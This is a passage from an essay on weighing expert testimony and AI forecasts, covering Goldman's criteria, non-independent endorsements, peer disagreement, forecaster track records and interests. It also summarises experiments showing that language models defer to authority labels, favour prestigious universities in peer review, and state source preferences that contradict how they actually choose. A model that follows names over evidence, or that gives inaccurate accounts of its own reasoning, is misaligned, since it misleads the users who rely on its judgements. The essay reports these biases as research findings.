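A novice can't check most of the premises in an expert's argument, but he may still be able to watch how a debate goes. Suppose Ann answers every piece of evidence that Bob offers, while Bob never answers hers. The novice can't tell whether Ann's answers are correct, but the pattern is some sign that she knows more. Goldman warns against relying on how quickly and smoothly she replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can reply that way without knowing much.

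An assistant can apply this test to AI forecasts by listing the main objections to a forecast and checking which ones its author has answered. An essayist who explains why past rates of improvement might not continue does better than an executive who names a date in an interview. But the test only works where someone has raised objections, so it can't be used on an essay that nobody has read.

Observers may also disagree about which forecaster was right. In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated how suddenly powerful AI would arrive and how much computing power it would need. People who know that debate well still disagree about whose view later events support.

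### Five endorsements or one

Suppose a claim starts at 10%, or odds of 1:9, and five people endorse it. Each endorsement alone has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the five reached their views independently, the ratios multiply to 32 and the odds become 32:9, or 78%. If one of them worked it out and the other four copied, the odds become 2:9, or 18%.

Goldman derives the general rule from Bayes' theorem. Let X and Y stand for two experts' believing the claim. The likelihood ratio for both beliefs together is

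P(X | true) / P(X | false) × P(Y | X, true) / P(Y | X, false).

The second fraction measures what Y adds once the hearer knows about X. If Y follows X blindly, Y is certain to agree whether the claim is true or false, so the fraction is 1 and Y adds nothing, even though Y is exactly as reliable as X. Y also adds nothing if Y goes along with X 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true, because the fraction is then 0.8 / 0.8, which is also 1.

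Y's agreement with X adds evidence only if Y would have been more likely to disagree had X been wrong. Y could have run a separate experiment, or looked for objections that X had missed and found that none of them worked. Suppose that each of the other four people checks the first person's reasoning in this second way, and would agree with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.75 if it were false. Each of their endorsements then multiplies the odds by 1.2, and all five endorsements together raise the claim's probability from 10% to 32%.

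The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a hearer could assume independence unless there was evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often take their views from the same person. He concluded that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. He wouldn't advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

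Forecasts from the heads of AI companies are partly independent, because each head can see test results that the others can't. But they also read one another's announcements, hire from the same pool, compete for the same investors and know the same published trends in computing power. When a third chief executive predicts an early date, an assistant should raise the probability it gives to an early date by less than it did for the first.

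Deference can also be circular. Suppose Carla publishes an estimate of 20%, and Dev, who has no evidence of his own, adopts it. Carla treats his agreement as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 and moves to 33%. Dev follows her, so she counts his agreement again and moves to 50%, though neither of them has learned anything about AI. Forecasters can avoid this by publishing two numbers, one based on their own reading of the evidence and one that also accounts for other people's opinions. Other forecasters can then use the first number, which doesn't include their own opinions.

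### When equals disagree

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In papers from 2007, Adam Elga and David Christensen defended the equal-weight view, under which a person who disagrees with a peer should give both opinions the same weight. In Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic each work out a share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Their only evidence of a mistake is the disagreement, which is equally evidence against each of them, so neither can fairly conclude that the other made it.

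Thomas Kelly replied that the view leaves out the evidence the peers started with. Suppose two peers read the same file, which supports giving a claim a 20% probability. One says 20% and the other says 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, and the one who read the file correctly moves as far as the one who misread it. Kelly thinks they should weigh the file together with both opinions, which keeps the answer closer to 20%. In a 2010 paper, he accepted that the opinions of enough independent peers could outweigh the file.

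An assistant weighing AI forecasts should take into account any mistake it can see in one forecaster's reasoning, as Kelly says, even if the two forecasters look equally qualified. If it can't check the reasoning, it has no better starting point than giving both forecasts equal weight.

Even then, giving the two forecasts equal weight doesn't determine a single number. If LeCun's "effectively zero" means one in 10,000, the simple average of that and Yampolskiy's 99% is about 50%, while averaging their log-odds gives about 9%. An assistant that reports a midpoint has to choose a formula, and that choice affects the result more than anything in the two men's biographies.

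Elga doubted that his view applied to messy disputes such as the one over abortion. People on opposite sides usually disagree about many related questions too, so each has reason to consider the other a worse judge rather than a peer. The dispute over AI risk looks similar, because Field found that respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. People who thought that catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and that humans could always turn them off. People in the other cluster expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Each camp's views on these related questions therefore give it a reason to dismiss the other's judgment, but an outsider who hasn't settled those questions doesn't have that reason.

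### What a researcher's credentials certify

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. When a university awards a doctorate, it certifies that the student has mastered the methods its examiners consider fundamental and accepts what they regard as the basic facts. A doctorate in machine learning therefore shows that its holder can probably train and evaluate models, but it doesn't show that they can predict when AI will automate accountancy, because examiners don't test that.

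*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of people with such credentials. In autumn 2023, the survey polled 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later.

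An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the survey's forecasts for tasks and occupations were nearly 70 years apart, and the survey team couldn't explain the gap. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first considered four specific jobs, from truck driver to AI researcher. Some of them may also have pictured employers actually replacing workers, though they were told to consider only what was feasible.

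A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Some respondents named the year by which the milestone about tasks would have a 50% chance of being reached, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and their combined answers put the 50% point 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted the two versions equally to get a forecast of 2047. They described their respondents as experts in AI research who might lack forecasting skill.

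These answers came before most of the progress that people argue about today, and they were already changing quickly, since a similar survey in 2022 had put the date for all tasks at 2060. They still give a reason to be careful with any sentence that begins "AI researchers expect", because one user can quote 2047 and another 2116 from the same survey.

A newer source is *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction. Its standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters estimated when a commercially available system would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance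 of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

Journalists often leave out the assumption that the predicted event will happen this century. A forecaster who gives the event an 80% chance of happening this century, and a 50% chance of happening by 2050 *if* it happens this century, gives it roughly a 40% chance of happening by 2050. Without the assumption, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened would be somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

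The outcome of the panel's question also depends on whether more than half of the panellists will *agree* that such a system exists, so each panellist is partly predicting the others' answers. An earlier question of this kind caused a problem. In a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, a reader thanks the Forecasting Research Institute for revising its report after an error over how to treat predictions about other people's answers.

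### Track records so far

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice who doesn't know the right answers can't grade an expert's past ones, but Goldman points out that anyone can check some answers later. Few people in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to look up and see. Onlookers who never learn astronomy can still conclude that an astronomer who keeps getting such dates right must know something. The inference is stronger when there were many possible answers, because a lucky guess is then less likely.

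People who forecast AI have only recently begun to receive grades of this kind. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 had resolved. Four of the 38 were about AI. Three of these concerned scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems for models), and the fourth concerned when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

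| Outcome that occurred | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse on every line. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' on each line and multiplying the four results gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. That figure overstates the evidence, because all four results reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, which makes them closer to one test than to four independent ones. A fair ratio is probably nearer to that for a single line, which ranges from about 2 to 4.

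On mathematics, a later group of experts expected faster progress than an earlier one. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since substantial help counts in the second forecast but not in the first.

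Forecasters do better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was about right on two AI benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, which tests cybersecurity skills. From the reasons forecasters gave, Epoch's analyst guessed that some hadn't extrapolated existing trends and that others had overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report high scores.

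Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has one of the longest records of forecasting when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. In 2009 he published a probability curve with the mid-2020s as the most likely time and an average of about 2028, according to AIgazine's *AGI probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline*. In 2011 he gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2028, though "human-level" doesn't specify which humans or which tasks.

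He has since become more specific. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, the same odds and date he gave in 2011.

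Much of the 22-year gap between Legg's 2028 and the panel's 2050 may come from their different definitions. Legg's date is for an agent that can do what most people typically do, and such an agent could still fall well short of the panel's standard, which is the best tenth of professionals in every office occupation.

Holding much the same date since 2009 is impressive, but the forecast isn't yet a success, because the date hasn't arrived. His record also looks better than it should because of selection. Many people made predictions about AI in 2009, and readers pass around the ones that look good now. Judging forecasters in general by the old forecasts that resurface would make them seem far more reliable than they are.

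Some forecasters have changed their minds in public. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* follows named individuals over time, because an average can shift simply when different people answer. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. These changes are some evidence that they respond to events. There is less reason to think this of a forecaster who never changes their dates or always moves them in the same direction.

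### Superforecasters or AI experts

The choice between these groups now makes little difference to the forecast date of AGI, since their medians are three years apart. It matters much more for forecasts of catastrophe. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned participants, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.12%. An assistant that defers to the concerned group will report a risk more than 160 times as high as one that defers to the sceptics.

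People who favour the superforecasters can point out that they earned their title by forecasting accurately on questions with checkable answers, while experts earned theirs in other ways. Superforecasters also rarely depend on AI for a living, and they didn't take up forecasting because AI frightened or excited them. Across the 38 resolved questions in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found them about as accurate as experts answering within their own fields. They did better on climate technology, where their median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, the experts' was 0.60, and the true figure was 0.01. The experts may therefore have been more accurate on AI because they tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study, and AI did progress fast.

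The other side replies that a record on elections and wars is weak evidence of skill at forecasting a technology with no precedent. Superforecasters often start from the frequency of similar past events, and human-level AI has no past cases to count. On the four AI questions that resolved, they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave them 24.6%. Forecasters who were that surprised by AI progress through 2025 have weak grounds for being nearly certain about what AI won't do by 2100.

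The tournament's designers had hoped to settle this by checking whether the most accurate short-run forecasters held distinctive views about long-run risk, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks were all close to zero. This weakens the case for citing short-run skill in support of either number. Two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, also did at least as well as individual forecasters from either group. Taking the median of many people's forecasts helped more than picking the right kind of person. It improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, while the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations.

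Superforecasters have also changed their views since 2022, so describing them as sceptical about AI progress is becoming outdated. In the 2026 panel, their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, two years before the experts' date. Both groups may still have underestimated the pace of progress. They expected that at the end of 2026, the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability would be one that takes a human expert about three and a half hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the evaluator METR measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes in May, before the survey had closed.

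### People who build AI and people who warn about it

If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, a novice should trust the other more. Goldman adds that interests also distort sincere opinions. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies could have got this result without faking anything, by paying for trials of the drugs most likely to work.

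A forecaster's statement is weaker evidence when it serves the forecaster's interests and stronger evidence when it goes against them. The executive's early date raised the assistant's estimate only from 20% to 27%. The same invented figures imply that the executive would not announce an early date with probability 10% if the forecast was true and 40% if it was false. The absence of an early date would therefore have a ratio of 0.25 and lower the estimate from 20% to 6%. So a chief executive who tells investors that AI won't replace professionals before 2035 deserves much more attention than one who says 2028.

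It is harder to tell how a forecaster's interests bias a forecast when the forecast is a warning. A company head who calls AI dangerous might lose customers or invite regulation, but the warning also advertises how powerful the product is. Campaigners against AI depend on the danger being large and near for donations and public attention. An academic who has called the danger absurd for ten years has a reputation to protect. Goldman worries most about a bias that affects a whole field, because a novice then can't check one member against another.

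Selection can slant a group's forecasts even when everyone in it is honest. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to join an AI company, and people who expect it to kill everyone are more likely to become safety researchers. For example, nine in ten employees at an AI company might expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, a far larger share than among the public.

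The staff may know something others don't, because they work with unreleased models and see how fast these improve. But if half of all qualified engineers expected such a discovery by 2030, and those who did were ten times as likely to join the company, about nine in ten of its staff would expect it whether or not it was coming. If only one engineer in five expected it, believers would have to be 36 times as likely to join, which is less plausible. So selection could explain much of the figure, but perhaps not all of it. As in the calculation about followers, the number of believers on the staff is evidence only to the extent that their share would be lower if no such discovery were coming. If it would be hardly any lower, only their reasons are evidence.

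Field found the same kind of sorting in views on risk. On a five-point scale of agreement with the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. He also found that the least concerned respondents knew least about the basic ideas of AI safety, and he suggests that explaining those ideas would help. But his survey measured concern and knowledge at one time, so it can't show which leads to the other, and each camp can use the result to explain away the other's view.

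The vast majority of the forecasts that Murphy and colleagues collected also fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. The panel includes people from industry, so the gap isn't simply between insiders and outsiders. This gives an assistant a reason not to assume that a few famous executives speak for everyone who knows the technology.

### The quarrel over deferring to Yudkowsky

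Yudkowsky, who had argued that arguments screen off authority, later became an authority himself. His 2022 essay "Death with Dignity" alarmed many readers by treating human extinction from AI as virtually certain. The researcher Ben Garfinkel thought some of them were just taking Yudkowsky's word for it, and argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) that people shouldn't defer to him on AI risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject.

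Garfinkel's evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's old predictions. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he expected it to lead to extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team might build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement building an AI that could rewrite itself, and he allowed that economic output might then rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Garfinkel also listed arguments for AI risk that he thought Yudkowsky had treated as much more rigorous than they were. He called his examples cherry-picked and said a full review would surely make Yudkowsky's record look better.

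Critics objected that the two clearest failures date from when Yudkowsky was about twenty, and that he has long disowned what he wrote then. He called the 2001 forecast a guess when he made it. Another commenter answered that disowning a bad prediction doesn't remove it from the record. Garfinkel thought the nanotechnology prediction was still informative because it closely resembled the current one. In both, Yudkowsky put an unusually high probability on imminent doom from an emerging technology.

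The later examples raised a deeper problem, because nobody can yet score those predictions by looking up what happened. Anyone who scores them must first take a position on the dispute that the scores were supposed to help settle. Some commenters thought deep learning had borne out much of what Yudkowsky said in 2008, because its simple general-purpose programs now do many different jobs. Garfinkel thought the huge amounts of data and computing power that deep learning needs counted against Yudkowsky.

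Another reply was that pioneers tend to have mixed records. Someone who makes bold claims about a new subject will be wrong in public more often than someone who waits, so marking forecasters down for this favours people who say little. On this view, Yudkowsky's readers should defer to him about which ideas to take seriously and correct for overconfidence in his numbers. Garfinkel agreed that originality and accuracy differ, but he was asking about accuracy. Readers deciding how to use their money or career may need to know whether the risk is 5% or 99%, and having the idea first doesn't make someone a good judge of that. Garfinkel also rejected the argument that the growing number of people who worry about AI proves Yudkowsky right. If someone had announced a 50% chance of nuclear war in 2020, and everyone else later raised their estimate from very low to slightly less low, the 50% estimate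 could still have been far too high.

Garfinkel's critics were right about selection. Suppose a determined opponent could compile such a list for 95% of overconfident writers with long public records, and for 70% of well-calibrated ones. The list's existence would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which makes it weak evidence of overconfidence. Garfinkel later accepted that he had given too little support for his conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky should get. But his more modest point still holds, that people had accepted a number because Yudkowsky was early, prolific and influential, and none of those facts shows that the number is accurate.

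### What the name still adds

Suppose the assistant has checked what it can of the forty-page essay and puts the probability at 20%. If the user then reveals that the essayist is a superforecaster, the assistant can rely slightly more on the parts it couldn't check, such as the assumption that past rates of improvement will continue. It shouldn't move far from 20%, because the tournament's groups differed little in overall accuracy and AI progress had surprised the superforecasters more. If the essayist instead turns out to work for a group that campaigns to pause AI development, the mid-2030s date becomes somewhat more credible, because a campaigner would have had reason to give an earlier one.

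The executive's statement raises the assistant's estimate to 27%. If two more heads of AI companies say the same, and each statement gets a likelihood ratio of 1.2 because they are only partly independent, the estimate reaches 35%. Treating all three as fully independent would have raised it to 46%. These ratios are invented, and the assistant should admit that it can't measure them. It can still say whether each fact about a speaker should raise or lower the estimate, and that a third famous name should change it less than the first.

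A forecaster's name also helps an assistant find out what the forecast means. If an assistant knows that a date comes from Legg, it can look up his definition of AGI. The difference between minimal AGI and the panel's version may shift the date by many more years than any judgement about his reliability would. The executive said that AI would outperform "most professionals at their jobs". If the executive's other interviews show that this means routine office tasks with a person checking the results, the executive and the essayist may not disagree.

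## What changes when only the name changes

On the invented figures used so far, a careful reader would raise the 2028 forecast from 20% to 27% because of the executive's statement. Experiments on language models differ in what information they give the model besides the name, and that affects how far the model's answer should move.

In a bare-endorsement experiment, the model learns that somebody favours an answer but not why, like a user who has only the executive's date. The name is then real evidence, and ignoring it would waste information. In a whole-text experiment, the model reads a complete statement or paper, as an assistant would read the forty-page essay, and only the credited author varies. Any change in the model's judgement is a name effect, and a large one is harder to justify because the model has already read the reasons. Some effect can still be right, since the expert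 with hidden evidence moved a hearer who had followed the whole argument from 80% to 86%, but an effect of 25 points would need much stronger justification.

### A physician and a first-year student

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, varied the endorser's rank. They took multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine and added a line after each attributing an answer, such as B, to a person of a certain rank. In medicine, the four ranks ranged from first-year medical student to board-certified physician. Each question appeared nine times: once with no endorsement, four times with a correct one and four times with a wrong one. All eleven models were open and small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

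In most cases, the higher the endorser's rank, the more the endorsement shifted the models' answers, whether towards the right answer or away from it. The clearest example is DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. With no endorsement, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the full DeepSeek-R1 got 54.3% right.

| Who endorsed an answer | Accuracy when the endorser was right | Accuracy when the endorser was wrong |
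|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

A physician's wrong answer lowered the model's accuracy by 35.6 points and made it more confident, while a correct answer raised accuracy by 38.1 points. Whether following physicians helps depends on how often they are right, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model should ignore them. The gains and losses balance when physicians are right 48% of the time, and a board-certified physician should do better than that on a medical exam. Phi-4-Reasoning got 69.5% right unaided, so it needs more accurate advice and breaks even at 57%.

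When a first-year medical student endorsed the *correct* answer, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by 12.7 points, as if the endorsement were a reason to avoid that answer. Accuracy also fell for two of Google's Gemma models, by 8 and 9 points. In Guo and colleagues' formula, an endorsement counts against an option only if the endorser does worse than guessing, and there is no reason to think medical students do. An assistant with the same habit would rate the essayist's forecast lower merely because the essayist has no rank.

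Some of the other results are hard to interpret. Mammen and colleagues took each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters, without letting it write anything first. Four of the models are reasoning models, which normally work through a problem in writing before they answer, so their being about as susceptible as the others doesn't show that reasoning fails to help. Some models were also close to guessing. Qwen3-4B-Thinking got 25.7% on MedQA, so it had few correct answers to change. And Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy on MedQA rose by 18 points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, which deference can't explain.

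Deference to bare endorsements isn't confined to small models. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) also found it in GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 when a note cited a "verified source".

### Experts, friends and other models

AI assistants increasingly read the output of other AI systems as well as people's opinions. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, compared the two. They tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1, which are all more capable than most of the models Mammen and colleagues tested, though none is a current leading model. The yes/no questions came from three sets of 300, covering reading comprehension, general questions that take several steps of reasoning, and moral judgements. In each prompt, the researchers told the model that one, three, five or nine friends, domain experts or other language models had all given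 the same answer, which was right about half the time.

When nine advisers labeled as experts gave the same wrong answer to a reading question, the tested models repeated it 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% when the advisers were labeled as language models. Without any advice, the tested models got about 11% of these questions wrong, so the expert label added about 25 points of error and the language model label about five. Advisers labeled as friends had about as much influence as those labeled as language models. The label mattered more than the number of advisers who agreed.

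Bajaj and Tiganj could also measure the shift in log-odds for Llama. On reading questions, nine mistaken experts moved the log-odds by an average of 7.97 towards their answer, which multiplies the odds by about 2,900. A shift that large would be justified if the experts had reached their answers independently and each was right only 71% of the time. The same calculation gives 60% for other language models and 56% for friends. None of these accuracies is unreasonable, but the assumption of independence is weaker because the prompt didn't say whether the nine had consulted one another.

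In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The tested models rarely changed their answer, but when they did, they moved towards a human expert 91% of the time on reading questions and 95% on reasoning questions. If the human was only a friend, they sided with the other language model about 60% of the time. Preferring the model to a friend is sensible on questions that language models get right nine times in ten.

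The models deferred most on the moral questions, following nine wrong experts 64% of the time and nine wrong language models 39% of the time. They had also agreed less with the dataset's labels on these questions to begin with, between 62% and 87% of the time. That suggests names matter most where a model is least sure of its own answer, which would be a problem for contested forecasts. But the three question sets differ in other ways, and it isn't clear what a "domain expert" on a moral vignette would be an expert in.

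### Invented facts and repeated claims

A model may have learned an exam answer in training, but it can't have learned whether AI will outperform professionals by the end of 2028. Schuster and colleagues came closer to the forecasting case by using facts about invented people, buildings and organisations. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and the model had to choose between them. The researchers showed the tables first without sources and then with them, and measured how much the sources shifted the probability of each answer. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

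The models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but giving a person an academic title made little difference.

That last result seems to conflict with the strong effect of rank on medical questions. One explanation is that a physician's rank is relevant to a medical question, while having a doctorate doesn't help anyone know when an imaginary building opened. If so, the models were responding partly to expertise on the question asked, as they should. But the two experiments also differ in format and in most of the models tested, so the comparison is only suggestive.

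When the same table appeared twice under one social media user's name, the models moved towards it by an average of 30 points and preferred it to the government's table, reversing the earlier ranking. The shift was 34 points when the two copies came from different users, but only 6 when the prompt showed the table once with both users named above it.

The models responded far more to how often the text appeared than to how many people it came from. A search that returns the executive's forecast from ten news sites could have the same effect, even though all ten quote one interview.

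Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In most of the 195 comparisons, the models stated the same preference they had shown when choosing between tables, but more strongly. In 38, they stated the opposite preference. A user therefore can't find out how much a name influences an assistant by asking it.

### What an answer key can show

Calculating the 48% threshold above which following a physician helps requires an answer key. The key can also show that a model moves away from a student's correct answers, which is a mistake regardless of how much weight authority should get.

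But physicians both outrank first-year students and know more of the medicine that MedQA tests, so a model that had learned to follow whoever has the grander title would do as well on it as a model that had learned who tends to be right about medicine. The two models would behave differently on the 2028 forecast, where the executive has the grander title and nobody knows who tends to be right.

Exam scores also show a name's influence only when it changes the answer. An assistant asked to forecast an event in 2028 gives a probability, and a famous name could raise that from 20% to 40% without turning a "no" into a "yes". And the experimenters decide how often the endorser is wrong. This is useful for measuring influence, but the resulting fall in accuracy doesn't show how much harm deference does in ordinary use, where physicians are wrong less often.

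Researchers can measure the effect of a name without knowing whether the forecast is correct, by giving a model the same full essay under different names. If the model puts the chance that AI will outperform professionals by 2028 at 20% under one name and 45% under another, the name effect is 25 percentage points.

### When evidence comes with the name

Many claims reach an assistant with a summary of the evidence rather than a bare endorsement or the full argument. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) varied authority and evidence separately, using 12 health claims. Four were clearly false (for example, that 5G signals break the bonds in human DNA), four were overstated, and four were defensible but put in absolute terms (for example, that static stretching before exercise "provides no performance benefit"). Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok-3 and GPT-4o first rated their agreement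 with each claim on a seven-point scale. Each model then wrote a statement contradicting its own view. It later saw that statement attributed to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, along with one of four supporting studies, from an uncontrolled pilot with 24 people to a randomised trial with 8,200.

Authority's effect depended heavily on the model and the claim. When the evidence was weak, GPT-4o moved further for a more authoritative source in every comparison about ice baths and in seven out of eight about fasting. Grok-3 moved by roughly two points on fasting whoever the source was. Llama moved six points on stretching, the full length of the scale, after an anonymous Reddit user cited the 24-person pilot, so a better source couldn't have moved it further. If any contradiction is enough to reverse a model's view, its problem is more basic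 than respect for authority.

In the main text, Qi and Lerman correct for each model's starting position and find persuasion on the absolutist claims, with "no consistent backfire" (resistance to authoritative sources). An appendix to the paper does describe the models as resisting, but it relies on raw changes in the ratings, which fall when a model that had agreed with a claim is persuaded to drop it. So the experiment gives no good reason to think that a famous name makes models more resistant.

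Their main measure, Trust Elasticity, also needs careful interpretation. It divides the change in a rating by the source's level (1 to 4) times the evidence's level (1 to 4). A two-point change from the Reddit user with the pilot study scores 2, while the same change from the WHO with the large trial scores 0.125. The paper concludes from scores close to zero that all four models were nearly immune to clearly false claims. Yet the WHO's name moved their ratings an average of one to two points towards those claims. A model told that the WHO thinks 5G breaks DNA would do better to doubt that the WHO said it, much as Zagzebski's patient should doubt the physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour.

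### The same manuscript from another university

Peer review is a good test of the name effect because the reviewer has the entire paper. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to assess ten papers from the journal *PNAS* as an editor and as a reviewer. They attached 40 invented names and four real universities to the papers. The universities were Harvard, Stanford and two much less famous public universities in the same states. They repeated every combination 50 times and collected 402,500 responses.

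The effects were small. The model gave papers from the less famous universities quality scores about 1% lower when acting as editor and 0.6% lower when acting as reviewer. As reviewer, it recommended rejecting them 7.2% of the time, compared with 6.7% overall, a difference that is only just statistically significant.

Showing an author at all had a larger effect. It cut recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, which Howell and colleagues also express as roughly 25% of the average rejection rate. The anonymous condition contained only 500 reviews, so 1.7 points amounts to eight or nine rejections, fewer than the 25% figure might suggest. The ten papers had already passed review at a leading journal, and Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for weaker papers, where a small influence could change the decision.

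They argue that, because the text is identical, the university gives the reviewer no further information about the work, so a model that responds to it is responding to status. This is true within the experiment, where the universities were assigned at random, but the model had no access to that information. Readers of a manuscript have to trust that somebody ran the experiments and recorded the data properly, and a reader who can't check might reasonably take a little reassurance from a laboratory's reputation. That reasoning could justify a penalty of about 1% at most.

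The defence also requires the model's assumptions about universities to be accurate. When the researchers had a related model invent CVs for the same authors, it gave tenure far more often to those at famous universities, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive ones.

The team had to disguise the papers before the experiment because GPT-4o-mini had correctly identified who wrote six of the ten. It could do this even though the papers came out after its training data ended, because drafts and press coverage had circulated earlier. An assistant might also recognise a well-known forecaster's essay even with the name removed.

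Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, ran a similar test with 252 machine-learning papers and nine models, most of them small and all now old. They gave each paper an author from one of eight highly ranked universities or one of eight lower-ranked ones. Most ratings were the same either way. Where they differed, the paper usually got a higher rating with the highly ranked university. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the highly ranked university led to a higher rating in 25% of the comparisons on accepted papers and a lower one in 7%. With Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 1.7% and 1.1%.

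Whole-number ratings can miss small preferences, so Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated an average rating from the probabilities the model gave to each possible score. On accepted papers, the whole-number ratings from a small model called Ministral 8B tied 94% of the time, but by the average rating the highly ranked university won 69% of comparisons and lost 27%. These percentages show that the preference is widespread but not how large it is, because a lead of 0.01 on a ten-point scale counts as much as a lead of two points.

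An author's publication record also made a difference. In over 40% of comparisons, several models gave a higher rating to an author with 100 papers at leading venues than to one with none, and they rarely did the reverse. A long record is better evidence of careful work than a university's name, but the reviewer can still judge the paper itself.

The pattern seen with *PNAS* and machine-learning papers also appears with economics papers. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) used more than 1,000 of them. According to Howell and colleagues' summary, models could tell good papers from bad but still rated a paper higher when it carried the name of a top male economist or an elite institution than when it carried no name.

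### Speakers who are out of character

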